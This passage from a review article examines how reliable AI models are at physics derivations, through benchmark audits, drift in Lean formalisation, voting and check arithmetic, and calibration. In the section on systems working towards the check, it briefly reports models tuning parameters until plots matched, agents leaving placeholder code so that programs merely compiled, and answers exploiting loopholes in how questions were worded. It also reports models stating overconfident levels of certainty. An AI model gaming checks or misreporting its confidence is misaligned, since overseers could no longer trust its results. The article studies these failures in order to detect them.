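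A more serious gap is that nobody reread the 252 answers that these four graders had accepted. A grader can accept a wrong answer if the reference answer contains the same mistake or if the grader is too generous. If one accepted answer in twenty were wrong, that would add 13 model errors to the 12 that the auditors found. The other two audits are somewhat reassuring because they also covered accepted answers. Across CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, 55 questions needed no repair, and the experts counted seven model errors on those (13%), in line with the corrected scores.

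### The mistakes that were the model's own

GPT-5.6 Sol still got at most one accepted answer in four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions that remained after the corrections. Ansari and colleagues describe three patterns in these 45 questions, and hardly any of their examples involve bad algebra.

Sometimes the model answered a related question instead of the one it was given. One problem was to add three symmetry factors, the whole numbers by which physicists divide the contributions of certain particle diagrams. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals and got 35/384 instead of 192. Actual calculations usually need the reciprocals, which may be why the model used them. In all four attempts at another problem, about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength that the question explicitly rules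 out.

Sometimes the model overlooked a case that the question allowed. One problem asks which of several claims hold for electrons on a lattice. The model accepted the claim that the system is superconducting, but the question allows the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero, and then they can pair up but can't carry a current. In a CritPt problem, all four attempts left out the complex phase of some quantities that describe how particles respond to light. That phase can change the sign of the result.

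The model also sometimes used a valid result outside its scope. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path. The model used this to relate the places where the fragments land, but they can land at different times, so their landing places don't show where they all were at any one moment. In another problem, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a published paper that is correct but computes a slightly different quantity.

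The worst error in Schwartz's case, a formula that Claude had copied from a different physical system, was of this last kind, which unit checks and recomputation easily miss. A check of limiting cases would catch the error in the superconductor problem if someone thought to set the hopping to zero. Rereading the question is enough to catch the error in the symmetry factors.

### Fifty unpublished problems

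Whereas the Yale audit repaired old tests, TheoPhysEval, by Chandra and colleagues, used new problems, which avoids the worry that models have seen the questions before. Physicists in eleven areas supplied their own unpublished results or changed a recent calculation so that the old answer no longer applied. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way.

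According to Kagan-Kans, Astra initially seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the 50 problems, which experts had chosen and solved in their own specialties. To find out where it was struggling, the organisers showed it the experts' solutions and asked it to locate its own errors. Astra found errors in the experts' solutions instead. The experts looked again, agreed in every case and corrected their work, which brought Astra's score to 98%. The increase implies that four or five of the reference answers were wrong, compared with one of the model's.

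One of them was Andreas Karch, who checks his old papers daily with Astra. Its comments don't give an error rate, because a comment can be about a typo or a matter of taste, and Karch hasn't published a count of how many identified real mistakes. OpenAI gives him his subscription for free.

The correction of the answer key has the same limitation as the Yale audits, because the experts rechecked their solutions only where Astra's answer differed. Some of the experts had used AI tools to prepare those solutions. If an expert and Astra made the same mistake, the problem counts as solved.

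Astra's one failure with web access was on a problem that is close to a trick question. The solver is given a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, but the intended answer relies on a loose reading of the terms. No agent solved it. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it declared impossible to solve. People at least tend to notice when a solvable problem is declared impossible, because a physicist who has solved it, or has good reason to think it solvable, will ask again. A wrong number given to four decimal places doesn't raise the same suspicion.

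The other agents' mistakes look much like the ones in the Yale audit. Claude Opus 5.5 found the paper behind a problem about particles in swirling fluid and used the paper's starting conditions instead of those the problem specified. It didn't make this mistake without web access. On the black string problem described at the beginning, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 also found the older paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Without the web, these two and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash computed lengths where the problem needed areas. GLM-5.3 also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems that carried through to the later ones.

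These weaker agents solved between 21 and 34 problems with web access and between 25 and 31 without it. GLM-5.3 did worse with web access, mainly because of that sign error. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the research literature, since many of the problems need formulas that the agents could not look up.

Each agent ran only once, which limits what we can conclude from the scores. If we treat the 50 problems as a sample of similar ones, 49 successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The three-problem difference between Astra's two scores could easily be chance, and so could its lead over Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between these two agents and the rest is too large to be easily explained by chance.

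Error rates are changing quickly, though the exact figures are harder to establish. Leading models could solve about 60% of the problems then in the set when Suvrat Raju, who started the project, gave a talk about it in September 2026. The paper came out in October. Raju told Kagan-Kans there would be no second version, because physicists had already sent in the hardest well-defined calculations they could think of.

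### Grading the derivation as well

TheoPhysEval compares only final numbers, so a right answer reached by a faulty argument gets full credit. Systems score lower on tests that grade the argument.

PHYRD, by Zhang and colleagues, divides each problem into parts, usually four or five. A part earns credit only if every requested conclusion, the derivation behind it and the conditions under which it holds are all correct. PHYRD gives no half credit, unlike *PhysElite*, which gives half a point for a step that has the right idea and a local slip. On 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right and 68% of the problems completely right. Kimi K2.6, the weakest of the five models, got 80% and 49%.

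A gap between accuracy on parts and on whole problems is expected in any long derivation. If each part is right with probability 0.88 and a problem has 4.4 parts on average, about 58% of problems would have no mistakes if errors were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better because its errors cluster in the same problems. Across all five models, 78 of the 133 incomplete solutions failed on only one part.

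Most of the gap between these figures and the model's score of about 90% on the corrected tests comes from missing arguments rather than wrong physics. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, 20 were incomplete or unsupported. The other 11, or 4% of all 279 parts, contained an error of concept or calculation. The omissions are acceptable to a reader who needs only the formula, but not to one who needs to know when it applies.

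Some of the failed parts contain arguments that a final-answer test could well have passed. In one problem, two functions d₁ and d₂ depend on different variables, and their product always exceeds a fixed number η². The task is to prove that a certain system of equations can't have two solutions. Qwen3.7-Max's proof uses a lower bound for each function and includes the unjustified claim that the product of the two bounds also exceeds η². For example, if d₁ and d₂ never fall below 3 and η² is 8, their product always exceeds η², but using 2 as the lower bound for each gives only 4. The proof therefore has a gap, although its conclusion is true and one can prove it by using the actual minimum of each function.

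DeepSeek v4 Pro made a related slip about polynomials. It had three of them, found that every pair has a root in common, and inferred that all three share one. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample:

- Q = (1 − t)(1 − 2t)(1 − 3t)
- R = (1 − t)(1 − 4t)
- S = (1 − 2t)(1 − 4t)

Q and R share the root 1, Q and S share ½, and R and S share ¼, but no root belongs to all three. People made much the same mistake in the Higgs paper that Tooby-Smith corrected with Lean, where they confused "in every direction" with "for all directions at once".

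Some PHYRD answers are also disputed. When a model's answer differed from the reference solution, Zhang and colleagues checked both against the wording of the problem. One problem asks for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N, and they accepted either. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such ambiguities in advance by running an older model, Claude Sonnet 5, on draft problems and reading its responses. Their high scores are partly due to that preparation.

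Their error analysis also shows that a low score can partly reflect mistakes that have nothing to do with physics. Among the better half of their 39 models, 32% of failures came from not following instructions. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, correctly found both lowest-energy states of a supersymmetric theory but got no credit because it didn't put a box around them. This category also includes answers to a different question from the one asked, so not all of these failures are harmless. Conceptual errors made up 23% of failures in the better half and 47% in the weaker half.

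A further 23% of the better models' failures, compared with 13% in the weaker half, came from what Liu and colleagues call a strong prior, where the model replaces what the problem specifies with something more familiar. Kimi K3's rescaled charge, described earlier, is one example. In another, a model derived a quantity correctly in the problem's convention and then flipped its sign to match the usual one. The same habit may explain the added-up reciprocals in the Yale audit.

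It is harder to measure how often a right answer rests on a bad derivation. The 7.2% average from Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, relies on Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The field theorists agreed with this judge on 98% of final answers but only 73% of derivations. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the figures were 92% and 67%. With an error of that size, the true rate could be several times higher or close to zero, so the 7.2% is better evidence for differences between models than for the rate itself.

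All of these tests also use questions known to have answers. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents, of a type that had worked well in mathematics, on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. Such problems have no answer key, and a low error rate on a test is weak evidence that the next derivation for one of them will be correct.

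## Whether a passed check establishes the claim that was meant

A derivation can pass a check that tests a slightly different claim from the one intended. This happened when the program simulating the swinging rod reused the string's equation. Formal proof shows the problem most clearly. Lean leaves almost no room for mistakes in the logic, so if a formally proved result is still wrong about a pendulum, the fault lies in the statement chosen for proof.

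Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Does the proof establish the formal statement, the exact claim written in Lean?
2. Does the formal statement express the physical argument that its author had in mind?
3. Do the assumptions fit the system under study?

Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in the code. Somebody has to compare the code with the physics to tell whether it states the intended claim. Determining whether the assumptions hold for the physical system takes knowledge of that system, and sometimes a measurement.

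### Two pendulum proofs that Lean accepts

Suppose someone asks a model to prove in Lean that a pendulum's period for small swings is 2π√(L/g). The model could return this:

```
noncomputable def period (L g : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  2 * Real.pi * Real.sqrt (L / g)

theorem period_eq (L g : ℝ) :
    period L g = 2 * Real.pi * Real.sqrt (L / g) := rfl
```

The last word, `rfl`, proves an equation whose two sides are equal by definition. The proof is valid, but nothing in it describes a pendulum. The code names a formula "period" and then proves that the formula equals itself.

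Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) give an example of the same trick in *AxQM*, a set of 1,019 proof tasks from a textbook on quantum computing. The example concerns a body that starts from rest and moves with constant acceleration a. The code defines the distance travelled as ½at² and then proves that it equals ½at², which skips the student's task of deriving the distance from the acceleration. A genuine proof would take any function x(t) whose second derivative is a, with x and its first derivative both zero at t = 0, and show that x(t) = ½at².

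A pendulum theorem can likewise start from the equation of motion for small swings and derive the period. For a point mass on a string, it passes all three questions. Error (c) is to apply the theorem to a rod. The proof is still correct and the statement still expresses what the derivation's author meant, but a rod has a different equation of motion, so the theorem does not give its period.

### What Lean verified in FormalPhysics

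Drift is a difference in meaning between an informal claim and the formal statement written for it. Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, examined it closely in a dataset called FormalPhysics, which holds 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Each comes with a written solution and a Lean proof. One physicist produced it all in a month for about $50, as follows:

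1. The physicist prepared five model examples and drew 200 bare derivations from an older dataset, in batches of five.
2. GPT-5.1 turned each derivation into a question with a worked answer, and the physicist checked that the two matched.
3. GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the Lean code and revised it until it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it.
4. The physicist asked the model how well the code matched the answers. If the model's assessment wasn't good enough, the physicist told it to make the improvements it had suggested. After at most three rounds, the code counted as well aligned.
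5. A script split the batches into single proofs, and Lean checked them again.

All 200 proofs compile. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged that 72% of the formal statements kept the logic of the questions. That was the lowest figure among seven datasets, and the other six contain mathematics. Meadows and colleagues attribute it to Lean's lack of direct support for vector calculus and for Dirac notation, the standard notation of quantum mechanics. The review in step 4 may also have been too weak, since the physicist judged a model's opinion of the code.

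They also tested how well models translate the problems without a physicist's help. The table shows five of the 13 combinations of model and method. Formal validity is the share of translations that Lean accepted.

| Model and method | Formal validity | Kept the logic, according to GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Sonnet-14B, as an agent | 52% | 10.5% |
| Kimina-7B, one attempt | 51.5% | 10.5% |
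| GPT-OSS-20B, as an agent | 31% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1, with error messages | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one attempt | 4.5% | 73% |

Meadows and colleagues call the GPT-OSS-20B agent the leading method, although two other methods compiled more often, because those two mostly lost the meaning. They report a correlation of zero, to one decimal place, between compiling and keeping the meaning. They describe a trade-off between the two, but a real trade-off would make the correlation negative. It is safer to conclude that a model's compile rate doesn't predict whether it keeps the meaning, and even that is tentative with so few models.

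The absolute figures deserve little weight. GPT-4.1-mini judged that GPT-5.1 kept the logic in 76.5% of its first attempts, but a second, smaller judge put the figure at 28%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones write much better Lean. The scores also cover code that Lean had rejected, so the table doesn't show how many translations both compiled and kept their meaning.

Meadows and colleagues sorted the drift in their 200 proofs into four categories and asked what Lean had verified in each. A proof can belong to more than one category.

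| Category | What changes | What Lean verified in the example | Share of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notational collapse | A simpler object replaces a physical one, such as a number for a quantum state | A complex number times its conjugate is its size squared | Over 75% in quantum mechanics |
| Abstraction elevation | An abstract rule replaces the calculation | x − 0 = x | About 25% |
| Proof strategy substitution | The proof reaches the intended conclusion by another route | The intended relation between two second derivatives | About 33% |
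| Implicit premise selection | The formal version states assumptions that the original left out | A derivative, with the conditions under which it exists | About 25% |

Stating a hidden assumption is an improvement, and a change of route is harmless to someone who needs only the conclusion. Abstraction elevation is more serious. In the example that was reduced to x − 0 = x, the task is to show that a charge q has potential energy qφ(r) by adding up the work needed to bring it in from far away, where the potential φ is zero. The Lean theorem involves no force or work. It states that q(φ(r) − 0) = qφ(r) for any function φ, which could equally be a temperature.

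Notational collapse can lead to wrong physics later. Another problem concerns the operator N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip), which counts the energy quanta in an oscillator with position q and momentum p. In quantum mechanics the order of q and p matters, and in suitable units qp − pq = i. Multiplying out gives

N = ½(q² + p²) + ½i(qp − pq) = ½(q² + p²) − ½

The Lean version declares q and p to be complex numbers. The theorem is true as printed, because it stops before simplifying the middle terms. But qp − pq is zero for complex numbers, so anyone who built on the theorem could prove that N = ½(q² + p²), and Lean would accept each step. That result omits the ½ that represents the oscillator's zero-point energy, the energy it keeps even in its lowest state.

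### How common drift is

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare formal statements with the informal originals in three projects where agents had translated mathematics textbooks into Lean. In their own project, on numerical methods for differential equations, 42% of 95 statements diverged, compared with 25% and 18% in the other two. Some statements covered only part of a theorem, and others added assumptions that the book doesn't make. One theorem in the book holds for matrices of any size, but the agent proved it separately for each size from 1 to 7.

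Two of the researchers reread 20 of the verdicts. They agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten failures, so the 42% is probably somewhat too high. The 25% is less informative, because in that project the judge mostly compared the Lean code with the project's own descriptions rather than with the book. Meek and colleagues suspect that their own project did worst because Mathlib covers so little of its subject. Mathlib's coverage of much of physics is also limited.

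Drift also occurs in tests written for other people to use. Yin and colleagues found one in a task about simulating a quantum system in m steps, where the error should shrink in proportion to 1/m, so a single constant K must satisfy error ≤ K/m for every m. The formal statement lets K depend on m, which makes it trivial to prove by setting K to m times the error. Lean distinguishes the two statements, but a passed check doesn't show which one the author meant. Tooby-Smith's correction of the Higgs paper depended on the same distinction.

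A prover can also solve the wrong problem by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 on the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Testing a definition

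People can test a definition, though they can't prove it correct. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend testing it by proving its characteristic properties, along with known special cases, symmetries and limits. These proofs work like the small tests programmers write for each part of a program.

Which properties are proved matters more than how many. In the earlier example, kinetic energy was defined with ⅓ in place of ½. This energy is never negative, is zero at rest, and doesn't depend on the direction of motion. The correct energy also has these three properties, so proving them can't expose the mistake. A single further requirement does expose it, which is that the energy must change at a rate equal to force times velocity. If the energy is cmv², it changes at the rate 2cmv(dv/dt). Force times velocity is mv(dv/dt), so c must be ½.

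A tester could require any general definition of a pendulum's period to give 2π√(L/g) when all the mass is at the end and 2π√(2L/3g) when it is spread evenly along a rod. A definition that treats every pendulum as a point mass fails the second test, but someone has to think of including the rod.

Extreme cases can reveal a different kind of mistake. Lean defines L/0 as zero, so the `period` defined above is zero when g is zero, even though a pendulum without gravity never swings back. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to detect such hazards, statements with counterexamples, and contradictory assumptions. On about 10,000 problems from five tests and their variants, the programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 were real defects. Half of the 398 were unproved axioms in a single test, and several variants repeat the same problems, so these numbers don't give an error rate.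 The programs take little compute, but they can't detect when a true statement differs from the intended claim.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) goes further by testing what follows from a statement and what it follows from. A language model reads the informal claim and proposes consequences that it should or shouldn't have. Lean's automatic tactics then test which of these the formal statement has. For example, a theorem about a pendulum's period should imply that a string four times as long doubles the period. On 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements from mathematics, the method caught 89.6% of the formal statements that had drifted from the informal claim and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. A model that simply judged the pairs caught 63.3% of the drifted statements. If a quarter of all statements had drifted and the method worked equally well on them, about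 3.5% of those it accepted would still be wrong.

Mohammad and Sheikh also note that their method can't detect drift between two conventions with exactly the same provable consequences. The pendulum's equation is the same whether θ is positive to the left or to the right, so nothing that follows from it can be used to tell which convention the author chose, although the choice matters once someone adds a wind from the left.

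Numerical checks have a similar weakness. *Axioms for physical reasoning*, by Michael Douglas, considers a set of axioms about certain integrals that had passed 62 numerical checks to 40 digits. A language model told to look for faults still found three gaps. In one, the axioms guaranteed a suitable value at each point but not a choice of values that varies smoothly from point to point. Computing numbers at separate points can't reveal this gap.

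### Review, reuse and translation back into words

Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish two sources of trust in a definition. Trust by authority comes from a reviewer other than the author, and trust by reuse comes from later work that would have failed if the definition were wrong.

A reviewer can catch errors that no automatic test looks for, such as treating a rod as a point mass. For AxQM, one of the four authors compared statements with the textbook, and the paper thanks three other people for doing the same. It doesn't report how many mistakes these reviewers found, so readers can't judge how well the review worked. Review also depends on people having time to read. Krippendorf and colleagues warn that the rush to formalise with AI produces huge collections of Lean code, almost none of which a human has checked.

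Models can do some of this reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems whose defects they already knew. It found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Its warnings are useful for deciding what to read first, provided that someone then separates the real defects from roughly three times as many false alarms.

Yin and colleagues measured reuse in their library. For the median textbook item, 84% of the definitions and theorems it needs are also used by at least one other item. As many as 159 items use one of the Pauli matrices, which describe electron spin. A mistake in such a definition would have had to go undetected in all of those proofs. They rightly add that reuse doesn't guarantee that a definition means what was intended. The same team and its agents wrote the definitions and the proofs, so both could contain the same misunderstanding.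 Reuse by people outside the team, for other purposes, would be better evidence.

Reuse also tests only the properties that later proofs need. *Axioms for physical reasoning* describes a matrix of the wrong type that remained in the Seiberg–Witten formalisation for a while. It had the right determinant and every other property the proofs relied on, so they all passed, although the matrix contradicted the physics. Douglas concluded that one should test the properties that determine what kind of object something is, even if no proof uses them.

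Physicists who don't read Lean can ask for a translation back into words. Meek and colleagues had one model describe each formal statement without seeing the textbook, and a model from a different family compare that description with the original. They found drift this way in 40%, 26% and 19% of the statements in the three projects, almost the same rates as in the direct comparison. But the two methods often flagged different statements. Their verdicts matched on 73% to 78% of all statements, while chance alone would give about 52% in the first project and 70% in the third. Some verdicts were missing, which may have lowered the agreement a little. Back-translation therefore seems better for estimating how much drift a project contains than for confirming that a particular theorem was formalized faithfully.

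A translation could still help with the rod. A good translation of the pendulum theorem would begin "for anything that obeys this equation", and a reader could then ask whether the rod obeys it. But the translator may rely on names, so if the code calls its point mass `rod`, the description may call it a rod too.

### Does a short statement make the physics easier to check?

Yin and colleagues argue that formalisation leaves the reviewer to check only whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. Douglas makes a similar case for a short list of physical postulates. Error (c) supports both arguments. A written derivation may state the assumption of a point mass briefly on the first page, or not at all. In the honest theorem, that assumption determines the equation of motion, which is part of the statement, so a physicist who knows the rod's equation needs to compare only one line.

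Krippendorf and colleagues support formalisation, but they write that the hardest step in physics is often working out what to formalise. Yin and colleagues accept that no proof assistant can check the step from a physical object to its mathematical model, even in principle. Their example is the standard theory of superconductors, which assumes that electrons effectively attract each other and considers only a restricted class of quantum states. The temperature at which the material starts to superconduct follows rigorously from these two assumptions. Lean can check that derivation, but physicists must judge whether a particular metal meets the assumptions.

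Some physics never becomes a formal statement. Of 687 items in the quantum computing textbook, Yin and colleagues formalised 505. The rest included intuitive arguments, numerical computations, graphs to plot and research problems. This was a favourable case, because quantum computing is unusually close to pure mathematics.

Which side is right depends on the derivation. Stein's lemma has a long proof and a short statement that uses common definitions, so a formal proof saves readers a lot of checking. For a new model of an unfamiliar system, most of the risk is in the statement. This risk seems to be growing in importance, since few of the AI errors described in the Yale audit involved bad algebra. An AI that misreads a question and then formalises its own work can repeat the mistake in the formal statement, where Lean won't catch it.

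A short statement is also easy to approve without checking it carefully. Schwartz at first missed the wrong formula in Claude's draft because it looked natural, and it might have looked just as natural as a hypothesis in Lean. A reviewer of the rod derivation would do better to write down the equation of motion from the original problem before looking at the theorem.

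## Whether repeated attempts and stated confidence make answers reliable

Experts don't have time to write down the right equation before reading the theorem for every derivation. The strongest models now get roughly nine attempts in ten right on well-posed problems, and people can try to use the model itself to deal with the remaining tenth. They can run it several times and take the most common answer, keep trying until a check accepts an answer, or ask the model how sure it is. These methods work only if wrong answers differ visibly from right ones, and often they don't.

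### Voting over several attempts

Voting over repeated attempts picks the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. It works well when attempts fail independently and each is likely to be right. If each attempt is right with probability 0.8, the majority of five attempts is right 94% of the time, and the majority of fifteen more than 99%. But if each attempt is right with probability 0.4 and all the wrong ones give the same answer, a vote over five attempts is right only 32% of the time, and adding attempts lowers that further.

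The corrected scores given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol are averages over four attempts (mean@4). Ansari and colleagues also report pass@4, the share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts, which shows how often errors repeat. The last column below is calculated from pass@4.

| Test | mean@4 | pass@4 | Missed on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 78.7% | 91.4% | 10 of 116 |
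| CMT-Benchmark | 87.2% | 98.0% | 1 of 49 |
| CritPt | 87.5% | 94.4% | 3 of 54 |
| PHYBench | 90.2% | 95.4% | 4 of 87 |
| UGPhysics | 92.1% | 93.9% | 5 of 82 |
| PRISM-Physics | 94.6% | 95.9% | 3 of 74 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a model with 78.7% accuracy missed about one question in 12 four times in a row. If all questions were equally hard and attempts failed independently, it would have done so for about one question in 480.

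Across the six tests, 12% of the attempts were wrong. The right answer can win a vote over four attempts only if it comes up at least twice, which rules out the 45 persistently missed questions (of 462) described earlier. Voting would therefore still get about 10% of the questions wrong, apart from ties that happened to be broken in favor of the right answer. Even with high pass@4 scores, someone still has to pick the right answer out of the four.

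In the question about symmetry factors, all four attempts added the reciprocals, so a vote would have unanimously chosen the wrong answer. A model that mistakes a swinging rod for a weight on a string may well do so on every attempt, and would then give the period of the weight on a string each time.

Disagreement between attempts is more useful as a warning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%. These questions were about names and dates, where a guess can go wrong in many ways. Misreading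 a physics problem tends to lead to one particular wrong answer, so agreement between attempts is probably weaker evidence that a physics answer is right.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Instead of voting, one can run a check on each attempt and keep the first that passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that the check accepts a wrong one, and assume that it always accepts right ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

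p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), its reliability over 1,000 attempts depends on how many of them are right. When half are right (p = 0.5), the check accepts 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem where p = 0.02, the same check accepts 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% are right. To get back to 95% on that problem, the check could accept only about one in every 930 wrong answers.

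Repeating attempts until one passes doesn't change these percentages, because it raises the chances of accepting a right answer and a wrong answer by the same factor. With p = 0.02, a single attempt gives an accepted right answer 2% of the time and an accepted wrong one 4.9% of the time. Over eleven attempts, the number Yu allowed in the DualityCert experiment, these chances rise to 16% and 39%. If the model can't solve the problem at all (p = 0), the check has a 43% chance of accepting a wrong answer within eleven attempts, as with the repeated submissions to a reviewer described earlier.

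The 43% figure assumes that each wrong answer has an independent chance of passing the check. If the model makes the same mistake every time and the check is a program, the result is always the same, so the chance stays at 5%. Variety among wrong answers helps when answers are chosen by vote, because it splits the wrong votes, but here it gives the check more chances to accept a wrong answer.

In practice nobody knows p, but the number of rejected attempts is evidence about it. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be one the model solves half the time or one it never solves. If the check accepts the first attempt, the answer has an 87% chance of being right. If it rejects four attempts and accepts the fifth, the chance is only 38%, because four rejections make it likely that the model can't solve the problem. Anyone who shares an accepted derivation should therefore say how many attempts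 were rejected before it.

### When a system works towards the check

This arithmetic holds only if f is fixed, but f can rise if the system can learn what the check rewards. Training gives it many chances to do so. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training favors confidence and fluency over accuracy when a language model is the grader and confident, fluent answers score better.

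A system can also do this within a single project, without any training. Claude adjusted parameters in Schwartz's calculation until the plots matched, and in *More with Less*, agents left placeholders in programs that only had to compile and run.

A check can even pass an answer that exploits an unintended loophole in the question. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open conjectures in geometric analysis. Of the 11 it seemed to settle after the experiment began, two answers relied on the question leaving out conditions. In one, the wording allowed a constant a to be zero, in which case the equation imposed no real restriction. Both answers were correct for the question as written, and Lean accepted the proofs. A second model compared the formal statements with the informal ones and passed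 them all. The mathematicians noticed that neither answer settled the intended conjecture.

The usual remedy is a final test that the system has not seen. Suppose a grader checks a function for a pendulum's period against the correct values at five release angles, and the model can access those angles. A function that only stores the five correct values will pass, but it will fail at a sixth angle chosen after the model has submitted it.

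Yu built this remedy into DualityCert. For 111 of the 145 broken claims, the test that gave the model feedback compared combinations of up to three fields, while the final test went up to five. The feedback named the failed tests but left out the numbers, so a model could learn that two anomalies differed but not by how much. For the other 34 claims, the final test was no stricter than the feedback test, and withholding the numbers was the main protection.

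A test stops being unseen once the system can retry after failing it, and the system then gets many chances to pass it with a wrong answer, as in the example with eleven attempts. The test also has to come from the original problem, because reference values computed from the string's equation would never reveal the rod error.

### What calibration means

A system that can't avoid errors could still be dependable if it flagged doubtful answers. Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

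The most common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each band:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |c − a|

Here N is the total number of answers, n is the number in a band, c is the average stated confidence in that band, and a is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence for five of them and gets four right, and it states 60% for the other five and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each band holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

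A low ECE does not mean that the stated confidence is useful. The model in this example got six of ten right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had said 60% every time. But a constant figure does not help tell right answers from wrong ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

The Brier score detects this. It is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The original answers score 0.225 and the constant 60% scores 0.24. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the example gives 0.71.

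### How well models judge their own work

The conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues is the most recent measurement on research problems, though in mathematics rather than physics. On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or had faulty wording, which left 87.

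| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities add up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its expected calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better for both. Saying 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and saying 10% every time about 0.09. The model often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. The conjecture it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

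The model's confidence ratings ranked the conjectures better than they predicted its success rate, with an AUROC of 0.714 for the ranking. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). Someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the highest-rated conjectures. But the evidence is thin, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely linked problems. The model also chose the problems itself and left out any it rated below 50%.

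Predicting whether you will solve a problem is different from judging an answer you have already written. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined finished answers from information-seeking agents that used models from six companies. Of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 were rated below 50. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. In one group of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5, and 83% were right. That gap is modest compared with the one for conjectures, but a reader who sees nearly the same number on every answer can't use it to decide which ones to check.

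Results for some other models are more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the mathematics questions, but these were calculations with four options, far easier than a derivation with a hidden modelling error.

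Researchers disagree about why stated confidence is unreliable. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the stated number is just more generated text, and that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal reduced calibration error. If this also holds for long derivations, the signal could help identify wrong answers, but only for people with access to a model's internals.

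### Why scoring may reward guessing

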